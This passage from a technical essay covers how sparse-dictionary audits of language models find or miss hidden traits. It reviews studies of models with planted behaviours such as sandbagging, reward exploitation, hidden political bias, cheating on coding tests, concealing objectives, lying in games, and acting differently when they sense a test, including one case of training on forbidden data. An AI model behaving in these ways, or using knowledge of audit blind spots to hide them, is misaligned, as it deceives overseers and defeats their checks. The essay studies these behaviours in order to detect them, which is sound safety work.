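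| Discussions of flattery in novels | "Flattery" | Found, but it has nothing to do with the trait |

Adding "praise", "compliments" and "sycophancy" to the search wouldn't recover any of the first four latents. It would probably add more latents that, like the last one, concern a word or topic rather than the model's own behaviour.

Something similar can happen with real models. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on dictionary latents to predict whether a model needs an outside tool, such as a search for financial data, for its next step. The probes were right 75% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71% for Gemma 3 27B. Tatsat and Shater list the labels of the five most useful latents for each model. These labels include "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", but none mentions tools.

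These labels may well be accurate, since requests that need a tool often involve figures or formal wording. The latents would then help predict the need for a tool without representing that need. Whether or not the labels are accurate, a search for "tool use" would miss these latents. A search for security terms would have worked better in another of their tests, which predicted how risky the model's next action was, because the top latents for Gemma had labels about passwords and logging in.

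Splitting can make a trait easier to find by searching labels, although it makes the trait harder to find by ranking latents by frequency. If half of the labels are good, as the DECODE results suggest, one praise latent has a 50% chance of a good label. With four praise latents and independent errors, the chance that at least one has a good label is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same language model usually labels all the latents using the same kind of text. If that text contains almost no conversations with an assistant, all four labels could be about book reviews.

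An auditor can avoid some of these problems by starting with texts instead of labels. For example, they could collect flattering and level-headed replies to the same drafts, find the latents that fire differently on them, and read whole passages before looking at any labels. A language model could then write new labels from conversations like those in the audit. The new labels would probably show that the "five-star book reviews" latent also fires when the assistant praises a user's business plan.

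## What audits with sparse dictionaries have found and missed

Researchers have tried dictionary audits on real language models, with mixed results. In the largest test, a dictionary gave little help to an auditor who could also talk to the model. Smaller studies, mostly by people who already knew how a model misbehaved, have found latents that strongly affect the misbehaviour. Few of these studies investigated why an audit failed, so absorption, splitting and the other faults are usually only possible explanations.

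### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues summarize games that human teams played before AuditBench to look for planted behaviours. In one, three of four teams detected a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the training reward. In another, talking to the models wasn't enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses a language model as the auditor.

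The target models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many replies, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to hide it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing a model that behaves this way. To discourage confessions, the researchers then trained some models to imitate replies that didn't reveal the behaviour (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They trained the rest with KTO, which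 also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, so an audit that doesn't find the behaviour has missed one that the model does have.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list up to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on each model.

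| Tool available besides conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue a reply begun for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
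| Conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The dictionary helped little on any of the four kinds of model. On the hardest kind, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The five tools that read or change internal activity, including the dictionary, did best on models trained on documents and with SFT, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the two kinds of model trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points.

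A dictionary added little for flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding, because the agent reliably found these behaviours just by talking to the model. An auditor of the hypothetical flattering assistant might therefore do better to talk to it before using a dictionary.

The success rates are also weak evidence about false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, the agent knew this, and nine wrong guesses didn't lower its score if the tenth was right. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so a misleading latent could do more harm.

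### Two cases from AuditBench

The dictionary's most instructive result came with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. The model had learned this behaviour from documents and had also undergone SFT. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by talking to the model, and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. Labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

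Chance alone would produce a difference this large between two sets of 16 runs less than 2% of the time. But the case is a favourable example, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose it as an illustration and the model was one of 12 they had used to tune the tools, including the cutoff for discarding incoherent tokens. Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations, led to 14 successes, and two of the tools with generated prompts led to 15 each.

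The tool always used the same 50 prompts, so much the same list of latents was available in every run with the dictionary. The dictionary had captured the topic, and its labels were good enough to lead the agent to the answer half of the time. The eight failures were therefore probably due to mistakes by the agent.

In the second case, the model cheats on impossible programming problems. It writes code that produces the expected answers for the known test cases, then presents the code as a complete solution. The dictionary tool returned relevant labels, including "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for this kind of cheating.

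Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the agent's difficulty in forming the right hypothesis. That seems right, but the labels described only a topic, so to find the behaviour the agent still had to think of setting an impossible problem and checking the solution. A latent for cheating would have been a much better clue. The dictionary may not have had one, the latent may not have fired on the 50 prompts, or a filter may have removed it.

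The agent also misread or failed to collect evidence from sources other than dictionaries. One model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. In another configuration, the agent was able to make the model continue plain text, but in two thirds of its runs it never did.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent achieves with it the tool-to-agent gap. To study the tools separately from the agent, they told a language model what the planted behaviour was and had it judge whether each tool output was strong evidence of that behaviour. In this test of the dictionary, they used only the prompt "What is your goal?", whereas the agent received latents from 50 prompts. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't give an exact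 measure of how much useful evidence the agent failed to use.

### Faults that AuditBench can't tell apart

The dictionary tool had two limitations unrelated to how well the dictionary represents a trait. First, its prompts were mostly questions about the model's secrets and hidden goals, such as what it is optimizing for that users don't know about. Those questions are unlikely to make a model flatter someone's short story or favour Russia in a policy discussion. Second, the agent couldn't choose other prompts, so it couldn't use the dictionary to follow up a suspicion.

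In the model that favours Anthropic researchers, none of the tools that use internal activity helped the agent find the behaviour. The agent did succeed when it used generated prompts to have the model write users' messages, in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. The dictionary might also have worked on a conversation with such a user, but the tool could not be run on one.

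Second, the filters could remove good evidence. The first filter is instructed to exclude labels about generic AI behaviours, single words and formatting, along with anything doubtful. The second gives low scores to tokens whose latents mainly concern the assistant's style of communication. Flattery and growing cheerfulness are styles of communication, so an accurate label such as "assistant compliments the user" could lower the score of the token it came from. The results don't show how often this happened.

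The other faults are equally hard to identify from a success rate:

| Possible fault | Why the results can't confirm it |
|---|---|
| Absorption | The study didn't check whether a general latent was silent on cases it should cover. |
| Splitting | All the audits used a single dictionary. |
| Reconstruction error | The study didn't test the error for signs of the planted behaviours. |
| Dictionary older than the trait | No audit used a dictionary trained on the altered model. |
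| Wrong labels | The agent always saw the existing labels. |

The dictionary's age may explain some misses, since it was trained on the original Llama before any of the 56 models acquired their behaviours. The old latents were still useful in the regulation case, probably because the original model already represented AI policy. Narrow training can also leave traces on unrelated text, as described earlier, which may explain why questions about hidden goals activated latents for regulation. If so, the same prompts would be less likely to reveal a trait that developed during broad training.

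### Silent deception latents

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started from the latents' labels, whereas the agent in AuditBench started from the latents that fired. They gave 38 models the transcript of a game with secret factions. The model plays a hidden leader who wins if the other players elect it, and those players ask it directly which side it is on. Every model lied at least once, although the number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 and the prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win.

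The researchers then searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for those with labels related to dishonesty, and checked whether they fired on examples of lying. Four did not fire on most of the examples: those labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. But the game involves secret roles throughout, so that latent might fire just as much when a player tells the truth.

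An auditor who relied on the four labels would have missed most of these lies. That much is a demonstrated failure of searching by label, at least for this dictionary. It doesn't follow that the dictionary failed to represent the lies, because several other explanations fit:

- The latents may respond to text about deception, such as news reports and novels. The labels would then be accurate, and the mistake would be to expect the latents to fire when the model itself lies.
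- The model may represent a lie in a game as playing a role. In that case, latents for betrayal or misinformation might have no reason to fire.
- A latent for games or elections may have absorbed the deception, or several narrow latents may have divided it between them.
- The information may be in the reconstruction error.

Some of the lies also came from another model. Besides the game, the researchers tested examples from an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its use of inside information. When a Gemma model processes these examples, it is reading a lie, which may activate different latents from telling one.

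In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered more than 100 latents in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game in which the factions are snails and slugs. Neither suppressing nor strengthening latents with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" stopped the model from falsely claiming to be a snail. But suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

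This is weaker evidence against the dictionary than it seems. If a deception latent is inactive when the model lies, suppressing it has no effect. Strengthening it isn't a good test either, because the model was already lying. If several latents contribute to a lie, suppressing any one of them may not prevent it.

There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents together sometimes prevented lying, but it also made the model much less coherent. Strengthening a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Strengthening a latent for people falling for deception made the model lie on prompts that otherwise didn't lead to deception. The first exception could mean that several latents share the behaviour, or only that strong steering damaged the model. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule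 out that lying is closely connected to the model's ability to play the game at all.

In their third experiment, they compared groups of responses without using labels at first. They wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted a Llama 70B model's responses into those that carried out the trade, those that only helped find one, and refusals. They then ranked latents by the difference in average activation between the responses that carried out the trade and the refusals. These two groups separated fairly clearly in plots of the latents, with dictionaries for both an 8-billion and a 70-billion parameter model.

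DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the latents capture patterns in ethical decision-making. But the most distinctive latents in the smaller model's dictionary have labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". An order to buy shares normally contains a quantity and follows a set format, while a refusal doesn't, so the latents may separate trade orders from other text without representing dishonesty. The researchers also picked the latents using the same responses they wanted to separate, which makes the separation look better than it would on new ones.

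The contrast between the experiments doesn't show that unlabelled latents detect deception better than labelled ones, because the tasks differed. In the trading experiment, the researchers also already had the responses sorted into groups, which an auditor looking for an unknown trait wouldn't have.

### Latents for a toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had much more success with emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

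The dictionary was older than this behaviour. The researchers had trained it on the base version of GPT-4o, before the model learned to be a chat assistant. It had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could fire on each token. They used it to compare GPT-4o before and after the bad advice:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens.
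2. They ranked the latents by how much their averages had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these latents, and selected the 10 that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.
4. They interpreted those 10 by reading the texts on which they fired most strongly.

The most effective latent, which was tenth in the ranking, fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to adopt a rule-breaking persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The rise in its activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments, although the researchers had used some of those models to choose it.

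This supports the earlier point that an old dictionary can reveal a new trait if the trait uses directions the original model already had. The researchers think that the base model had learned from ordinary text to represent toxic characters, and that fine-tuning made it act like one.

The researchers needed steering to find these latents. In the ranking by increased activation, only 2 of the final 10 were among the first 50 latents, and only 4 were among the first 100. Someone who read just the first 50 labels would have missed 8 of the 10 and spent nearly all of their time on latents with less effect on the behaviour. But steering worked only because the researchers already knew the behaviour and could grade it.

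The labels alone might also have misled an auditor. Many of the 10 latents respond to the character of a long passage, and the words on which they fire most strongly often have no obvious connection to that character. The label "first-person narrative" would hardly suggest malice, yet steering with that latent could produce misaligned answers.

Several of the other latents concern sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire and sarcastic fictional characters. Their decoder directions are more alike than those of random latents, so the dictionary may have split one general sarcasm feature. This is not established, however, because the latents affect behaviour differently. For example, the satire latent made the model give false answers, whereas the toxic-persona latent led it to recommend illegal actions.

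OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents that the original ranking missed because it covered only increases in activation. Among the latents whose activation had fallen most, the researchers found several for helpful assistants, with a causal link to good behaviour. In the flattering model, fine-tuning might likewise weaken a latent for frank criticism as well as strengthen one for praise, and an auditor who ranked only increases would miss the weakened one.

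The toxic-persona latent also gave an early warning when Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in the fine-tuning data. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the usual test still found no misaligned answers. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers knew which latent to watch because they had already studied misaligned models.

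The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test. The model did deceive users more often in other tests, for example by confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have. The researchers found that one of the other latents that had become more active in this model was for characters who lie to each other. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o increased the same kind of deception.

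Wang and colleagues' steering differs from the failed steering in *The Secret Agenda* in two ways. They started with latents whose activation had changed, while *The Secret Agenda* started by searching for the word "deception". They also steered a model that could still become more deceptive, whereas the Llama model was already lying before it was steered.

Someone who monitored only the toxic-persona latent would have missed some misaligned answers. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, including harmless ones, the model sometimes gave misaligned answers while the latent was barely active. These misaligned answers were often close to incoherent, and the researchers think they had a different cause.

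*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports similar latents in a Llama and a Qwen model, which makes it less likely that the main result is specific to GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively easy audit. They knew the behaviour in advance, could elicit it easily and had both versions of the model. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the bad behaviour was likely to be one of the largest changes. They also ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that bring out misalignment. The toxic-persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, but the researchers don't know how well they could then test the latents' effects without a known behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) also describes the method as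 comparing models before and after a problematic fine-tuning, which an auditor with only one version can't do.

### Concealment and confession

An independent analysis from 2026 used a public dictionary to look for signs of concealment in a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide that it did so. The model read 3,573 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed the objective and the other confessed it. The analysis then compared the latents at layer 50.

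The analysis found 43 latents that were more active on the concealing responses, after correcting for testing about 65,000 latents. One of the latents listed as passing has a p-value about six times too high, so the exact count may be slightly off. The signal still appeared in separate releases of the data, and disappeared when the analysis compared responses that exploited the reward with those that didn't.

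The analysis measured only the response in each pair. When it averaged activations over the whole conversation, the difference vanished. This is a fault in how an auditor might summarize the evidence, not in the dictionary or its labels. The same could happen with the flattering assistant if an auditor averaged a few sentences of praise with the user's long business plan.

It's less clear that the latents represent concealment. One fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on replies that compliment the question before changing the subject. Both may be common ways of avoiding an answer, whatever the reason. The responses were also written in advance, so the experiment didn't show the model deciding to conceal something.

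Comparison with the original Llama gives some evidence of which differences training created. One latent's difference between the two kinds of response was close to zero in the original model, which suggests that training created it. For the latent that fires on compliments, the difference in the original model was already about half as large as after training. So the latents probably reflect a mixture of learned concealment and ordinary evasive language. The analysis didn't include steering, which could have tested whether any of these latents contributes to concealment.

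The results may also be unreliable because the analysis encoded the average activation of each response. The encoder was trained on activations from single tokens and may handle averages badly. Encoding each token first and then averaging the latents would avoid this problem.

### Developers' audits before release

Anthropic has used dictionaries to audit its own models before release. Its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* investigates whether the model behaves well partly because it recognizes when someone is testing it. During training, a latent labelled "Fake or suspicious content" became more active on test scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. The label doesn't mention tests, so someone who searched for "evaluation awareness" could easily have missed the latent.

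Anthropic suppressed this latent and several related directions in automated audits covering 50 scenarios. With some of them suppressed, the model mentioned being tested less often and behaved worse. In one scenario, it had access to real user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally refused to train on the data, but with the latent suppressed it did so while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The strongest effects were clearly larger than those of suppressing random latents by the same amount, so general interference with the model doesn't fully explain them. Even then, the model's overall level of concerning behaviour was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

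This is good evidence that the direction can influence behaviour, but weaker evidence that it does so through the model's recognition of tests. As Anthropic points out, a direction could contain both awareness of a test and a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic considers this less likely because the texts that activate the latents don't seem to be about ethics. But reading those texts can't rule it out, because an absorbed feature may leave no trace in them, as with the latent for "short".

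Anthropic also tested whether the latents predict behaviour without steering. It sampled 10 responses from an earlier version of the model to each of 100 test scenarios, then used four latents to classify them. Among responses that didn't mention being tested, the latents separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. They did even worse on the prompts alone. Latents that have a strong effect under steering may therefore explain little of the ordinary variation in a model's behaviour. An auditor who took a latent's low activation as a sign that the model hadn't noticed the test would often be wrong.

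In 2026, Anthropic again examined internal activity in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. According to a summary called *White-Box Interpretability*, it trained a dictionary on a version of the model saved after the initial training on text. That reduces the risk that the dictionary predates the trait, although later training could still add something new. Anthropic also selected latents using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each latent would affect the model's output. This can find a latent that fires weakly but has a large effect, which a ranking by activation strength might discard.

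The labels in that audit include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". They look more directly relevant to misconduct than the topic labels in AuditBench, although such latents may also fire on text about other people's misconduct. Anthropic can report the traits it found and test their causes, but it can't calculate how many it missed, because these models have no planted traits to score an audit against.

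## Checks that tell the faults apart

A success rate doesn't show why an audit missed a trait. An auditor who suspects a particular trait, or who has planted one, can usually narrow down the cause with six tests. They all start from examples. For flattery, these could be pairs of replies to the same piece of work, one flattering and one frank, covering stories, poems, business plans and code. The auditor uses some pairs to train probes and choose latents, and keeps the rest for scoring.

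The two kinds of reply should differ only in the trait. If the flattering replies are longer or have more exclamation marks, the tests may measure length or punctuation instead of flattery. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that separated ChatGPT's text from human writing fairly well but fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions.

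### A probe against the best latents

The auditor trains a probe on the activations, finds the single latent that best separates flattering replies from frank ones, and trains further probes on the best 5 or 20 latents. The auditor scores each of these by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random flattering reply above a random frank one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

If one latent does about as well as the probe, the dictionary has captured the trait, and the fault is probably in the label or a filter. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If no single latent does well but a few together do, splitting or absorption is likely. If even 20 latents together do much worse than the probe, the dictionary has probably left the trait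 out. If the probe fails, the trait may be absent, readable only at another layer, or stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The replies held out for scoring should include a kind of work missing from the training pairs. Running the test on a partly random dictionary also helps, because Korznikov and colleagues found that such dictionaries can perform nearly as well as trained ones in probing.

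### Switching off latents where the main one is silent

Next, the auditor collects flattering replies that the probe recognises but the best latent misses. In these, the auditor switches off the other firing latents one at a time, leaving the reconstruction error in place, and measures how much less likely the model becomes to continue with praise. If one latent has by far the largest effect, the auditor removes the probe's direction $r$, of length 1, from that latent's decoder direction $d$:

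$$d' = d - (d \cdot r)\,r$$

If subtracting only the latent's contribution along $d'$ has little effect, the latent has probably absorbed the trait. Moderate effects from several latents suggest splitting. If no latent has much effect, the information may be in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, or the model may already have copied it to a later token.

### The reconstruction alone and the error alone

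An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, so its score along the probe direction divides exactly:

$$r \cdot x = r \cdot b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot r) + r \cdot e$$

The auditor averages each term over the flattering replies and over the frank ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The differences show how much of the gap between the two sets of replies comes from each latent and how much comes from the error. A large share from the error suggests that the dictionary left out the trait, possibly because the dictionary is old.

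The auditor can also train separate probes on the reconstructions and the errors, as suggested earlier. Smith and colleagues trained a probe on reconstructions to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. With a public Gemma Scope dictionary, it scored only about 0.002 below the probe on full activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 below it for unfamiliar ones. A check on only familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of the loss. If a probe on the errors detects the trait, the dictionary may still have captured it, because the reconstructions and the errors can contain the same information.

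The auditor tests whether the model uses what the autoencoder left out by removing only the trait's part of the error, $x' = x - (r \cdot e)\,r$, and checking whether the praise becomes less frequent. Running the model on reconstructions alone is a less precise test, and running it on errors alone would probably produce nonsense, because an error is nothing like a normal activation.

### Other dictionaries

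The auditor then repeats these measurements with dictionaries that differ in width, random seed and training data. If one latent in a narrow dictionary fires on the inputs that several latents cover between them in a wide one, the wide dictionary has split the feature. If the main latent misses more of the inputs it should fire on as width grows, absorption is more likely. A result that appears with only one seed is specific to that dictionary and is weak evidence about the model.

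An outdated dictionary is harder to identify, because a new one differs from it in more than age. Smith and colleagues started with public dictionaries trained on a chat model's activations, but the model was reading general text formatted as user prompts, with no replies of its own. Further training on real chats closed about half of the gap between single latents and the probe. The better training text caused that improvement, since the original dictionaries were no older than the model's chat training. An auditor can separate the effects of age and training text with the control copy described earlier.

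### New texts for the label

To test a label, the auditor needs texts that fit it, texts that don't, and texts of each kind that look like the other. For harmful intent, Smith and colleagues disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. For flattery, a text that only looks like it fits could be a glowing review the user pasted in, or deserved praise for good work.

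If a latent fires on texts that its label excludes, the label is too narrow or wrong. If it doesn't fire on texts that fit the label, either the label or the latent could be at fault. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" that had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, and it didn't fire at all on the French for "living room". The label might only need the words "in English", or the dictionary might have split the concept by language.

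Tian and colleagues generate new texts from a latent's own examples, without using its label. If the latent fires on these texts but not on texts written from the label, the label is wrong. If it fires on neither, the latent is unreliable.

### Steering

Finally, the auditor strengthens the suspected latent while the model comments on poor work, and counts how often the model praises it. The auditor repeats this with random directions of the same strength to measure how much of the change comes from general interference. If praise increases and the replies stay coherent, the direction can cause flattery. A latent that only responds to discussions of flattery should have less effect. However, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a latent can have a strong effect under steering and still predict ordinary behaviour badly. Ablating the latent during normal replies is therefore a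 better guide to what the model usually does.

### Patterns of results

| Pattern | Likely fault | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| One latent nearly matches the probe, but new texts contradict its label | Wrong label | The examples share some cue other than the trait |
| The main latent misses one kind of case, and another latent's effect there disappears without its trait component | Absorption | An arbitrary split, if the second latent has no clear meaning of its own |
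| Several latents together match the probe, and one latent does so in a narrower dictionary | Splitting | The narrower dictionary has merged two related traits |
| Most of the gap is in the error, even with new dictionaries of several widths | Reconstruction error | The probe combines many weak features, so no single feature exists to find |
| Most of the gap is in the error with the old dictionary, but a new one has a matching latent and the control copy doesn't | Outdated dictionary | A lucky seed, unless the result repeats |
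| The probe fails | Unclear | No trait, wrong layer, wrong prompts or a nonlinear representation |
| The probe succeeds, but removing its direction changes nothing | Unclear | The model doesn't use the information, has a second copy of it, or the probe relies on another cue |

### A worked diagnosis

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor examines the flattering assistant with a public dictionary made before the assistant was fine-tuned. Fifty general prompts activate no feature whose label suggests flattery, so the assistant seems not to flatter. Then a colleague notices that it has called a very bad poem "luminous".

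The auditor collects 400 pairs of replies, 100 for each of four kinds of work. Each pair has a flattering reply from the assistant and a frank one from another model, because the assistant never writes frank replies. A probe separates flattering from frank replies with an AUC of 0.97. The best old latent, "polite customer service", reaches 0.66, and the best 20 latents together reach 0.79. The trait can therefore be read with a probe, but a better label wouldn't reveal it. Along the probe direction, the average gap between flattering and frank replies is 2.0. The politeness latent accounts for 0.5 of this gap and the error for 1.5, the same proportions as in the earlier example of a new direction that an old dictionary lacks.

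The auditor tests whether the dictionary is out of date by training it further on the assistant's activations, and training a control copy on the original model's activations for the same conversations. The best single latent scores 0.84 in the new dictionary and 0.67 in the control. A second pair with another seed gives similar results. So the old dictionary missed the flattery because it was trained before the trait appeared.

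The new latent still has its inherited label, "polite customer service". Among newly written replies about stories, plans and code, it fires on 93% of those that flatter the user and 9% of those that are only polite. The auditor relabels it "praise for the user's work".

A score of 0.84 is still well below the probe's 0.97. The auditor breaks the results down by kind of work and finds that the latent fires on 95% of flattering replies about stories, plans and code but on only 4% of those about poems. For poems, the whole difference between flattering and frank replies is in the reconstruction error, so this looks like a reconstruction fault.

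That reading would be wrong. The dictionary's training data contained no frank replies about poems, so its poetry latent adds praise to every reply about a poem. This leaves no error on flattering replies, where the praise belongs, but on frank replies the reconstruction error contains an equal negative amount, which cancels it. The gap between flattering and frank replies therefore appears in the error even though a latent carries the praise.

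Ablation on the flattering replies shows that the poetry latent has absorbed the praise feature. Switching off this latent lowers the log odds of further praise by 3.0, while no other latent lowers them by more than 0.3. When the auditor first removes the praise component from the poetry latent's decoder direction, the effect falls to 0.2. The auditor can now report flattery for all four kinds of work, and can explain why the first audit found nothing and why the second seemed to show that the model didn't flatter poems.

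### When nobody suspects the trait

This diagnosis began when somebody happened to notice a poem. A probe needs examples of a trait, but an audit is supposed to find traits that nobody has thought of. If the auditor can already collect flattering replies for a probe, the dictionary seems unnecessary.

For known traits, the evidence supports that objection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on latents with five conventional methods on 113 classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether adding latents to the options would help a practitioner who chose the best method on validation data. Under ordinary conditions, this practitioner would have chosen latents in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding latents also gave no average benefit when examples were few or classes were very unequal. In direct comparisons with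 a conventional probe, latents didn't help when some training labels were wrong, and they generalised worse when the test data differed from the training data.

Earlier work had found a small advantage for latents when a classifier pooled them over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage, with pooled latents beating a last-token probe in 19.6% of datasets. When the conventional probe could also use all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a repeated pattern in which promising results disappeared once the researchers found a stronger baseline.

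Smith and colleagues found the same for harmful intent. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The best single latent couldn't fit the training prompts. About 20 latents together could, but they did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team lowered the priority of basic research on dictionaries, citing these results, other negative findings and known faults such as absorption.

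The results are harder to interpret as evidence about the dictionaries themselves. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single feature for harmful intent. In that case the probe combines many features, and the result doesn't indicate a fault in the dictionary. Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replied that even a perfect dictionary might not give better classifiers, because the test is based on the assumption that relying on a few understandable concepts helps a classifier generalise. That seems right, but a probe is still the better choice for an auditor who has good examples of a trait and wants to detect it.

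### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that dictionaries are most useful when nobody can name the concept in advance. Simpler methods are usually better for detection and steering, which start from a known concept. A dictionary gives researchers a long list of candidate concepts, from which they can pick those that meet some condition.

Peng and colleagues give the example of a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers selected the latents that best predicted clicks, labelled them, and then checked the labels directly against the headlines, which no longer required the latents. Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable latents do less harm this way because the later check can catch a false lead. Another study they cite used dictionaries to find what predicts human judgements in data for training assistants, and found a preference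 for some toxic responses.

This answers the objection only in part. A later check catches wrong hypotheses, but missing features, absorbed cases and misleading labels can keep the right hypothesis off the list of candidates. Other tools can also discover unknown traits. In the AuditBench case of the model sceptical of AI regulation, the dictionary led the agent to such a trait, but other tools did so more often. Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline in an earlier auditing game.

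The two methods work well in sequence. The auditor starts with a trait suggested by the dictionary, a conversation or a user's complaint, then collects examples and trains a probe for it. The probe tests the suggestion and shows where the dictionary has gaps. An auditor can also keep probes for a standard list of traits, such as flattery, political bias and cheating on tests. If a dictionary misses several of these, it probably also misses traits that aren't on the list.

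### Estimating how much an audit misses

To estimate the miss rate directly, someone can train a set of models with planted traits and have auditors who don't know the traits examine them. The miss rate is the share of traits the auditors fail to find. The six tests can then sort the misses by cause.

The estimated miss rate is rough unless auditors test many different traits. If they find 7 of 14, the miss rate is 50%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 77%. Even if they find all 14, the true miss rate could be as high as 19%. They would have to find 59 traits in a row to say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%. Repeating audits of one model helps much less than adding new traits, because the repeats mostly measure how much chance affects the results on that model.

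To interpret a clean audit, the auditor also needs a false-alarm rate $a$, which requires models with nothing planted in them. Let $m$ be the miss rate and $q$ the probability, before the audit, that the model has a trait of this kind. The probability that it has one despite a clean audit is

$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{q\,m}{q\,m + (1-q)(1-a)}$$

Suppose $q$ is 30% and $a$ is 10%. A clean audit lowers the probability only to 22% if the miss rate is 60%, but to 4.5% if the miss rate is 10%. The auditor can therefore report that a procedure known to find a certain share of planted traits found none here, and state how much less likely this makes such traits.

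This holds only for traits like the planted ones. Planting a trait by narrow fine-tuning often makes it easier to find, so the real miss rate may well be higher. Results from models that all flatter or cheat openly would also be weak evidence of whether an audit would catch a loyalty that appears only when one country comes up.

### Asking another model to read the activation

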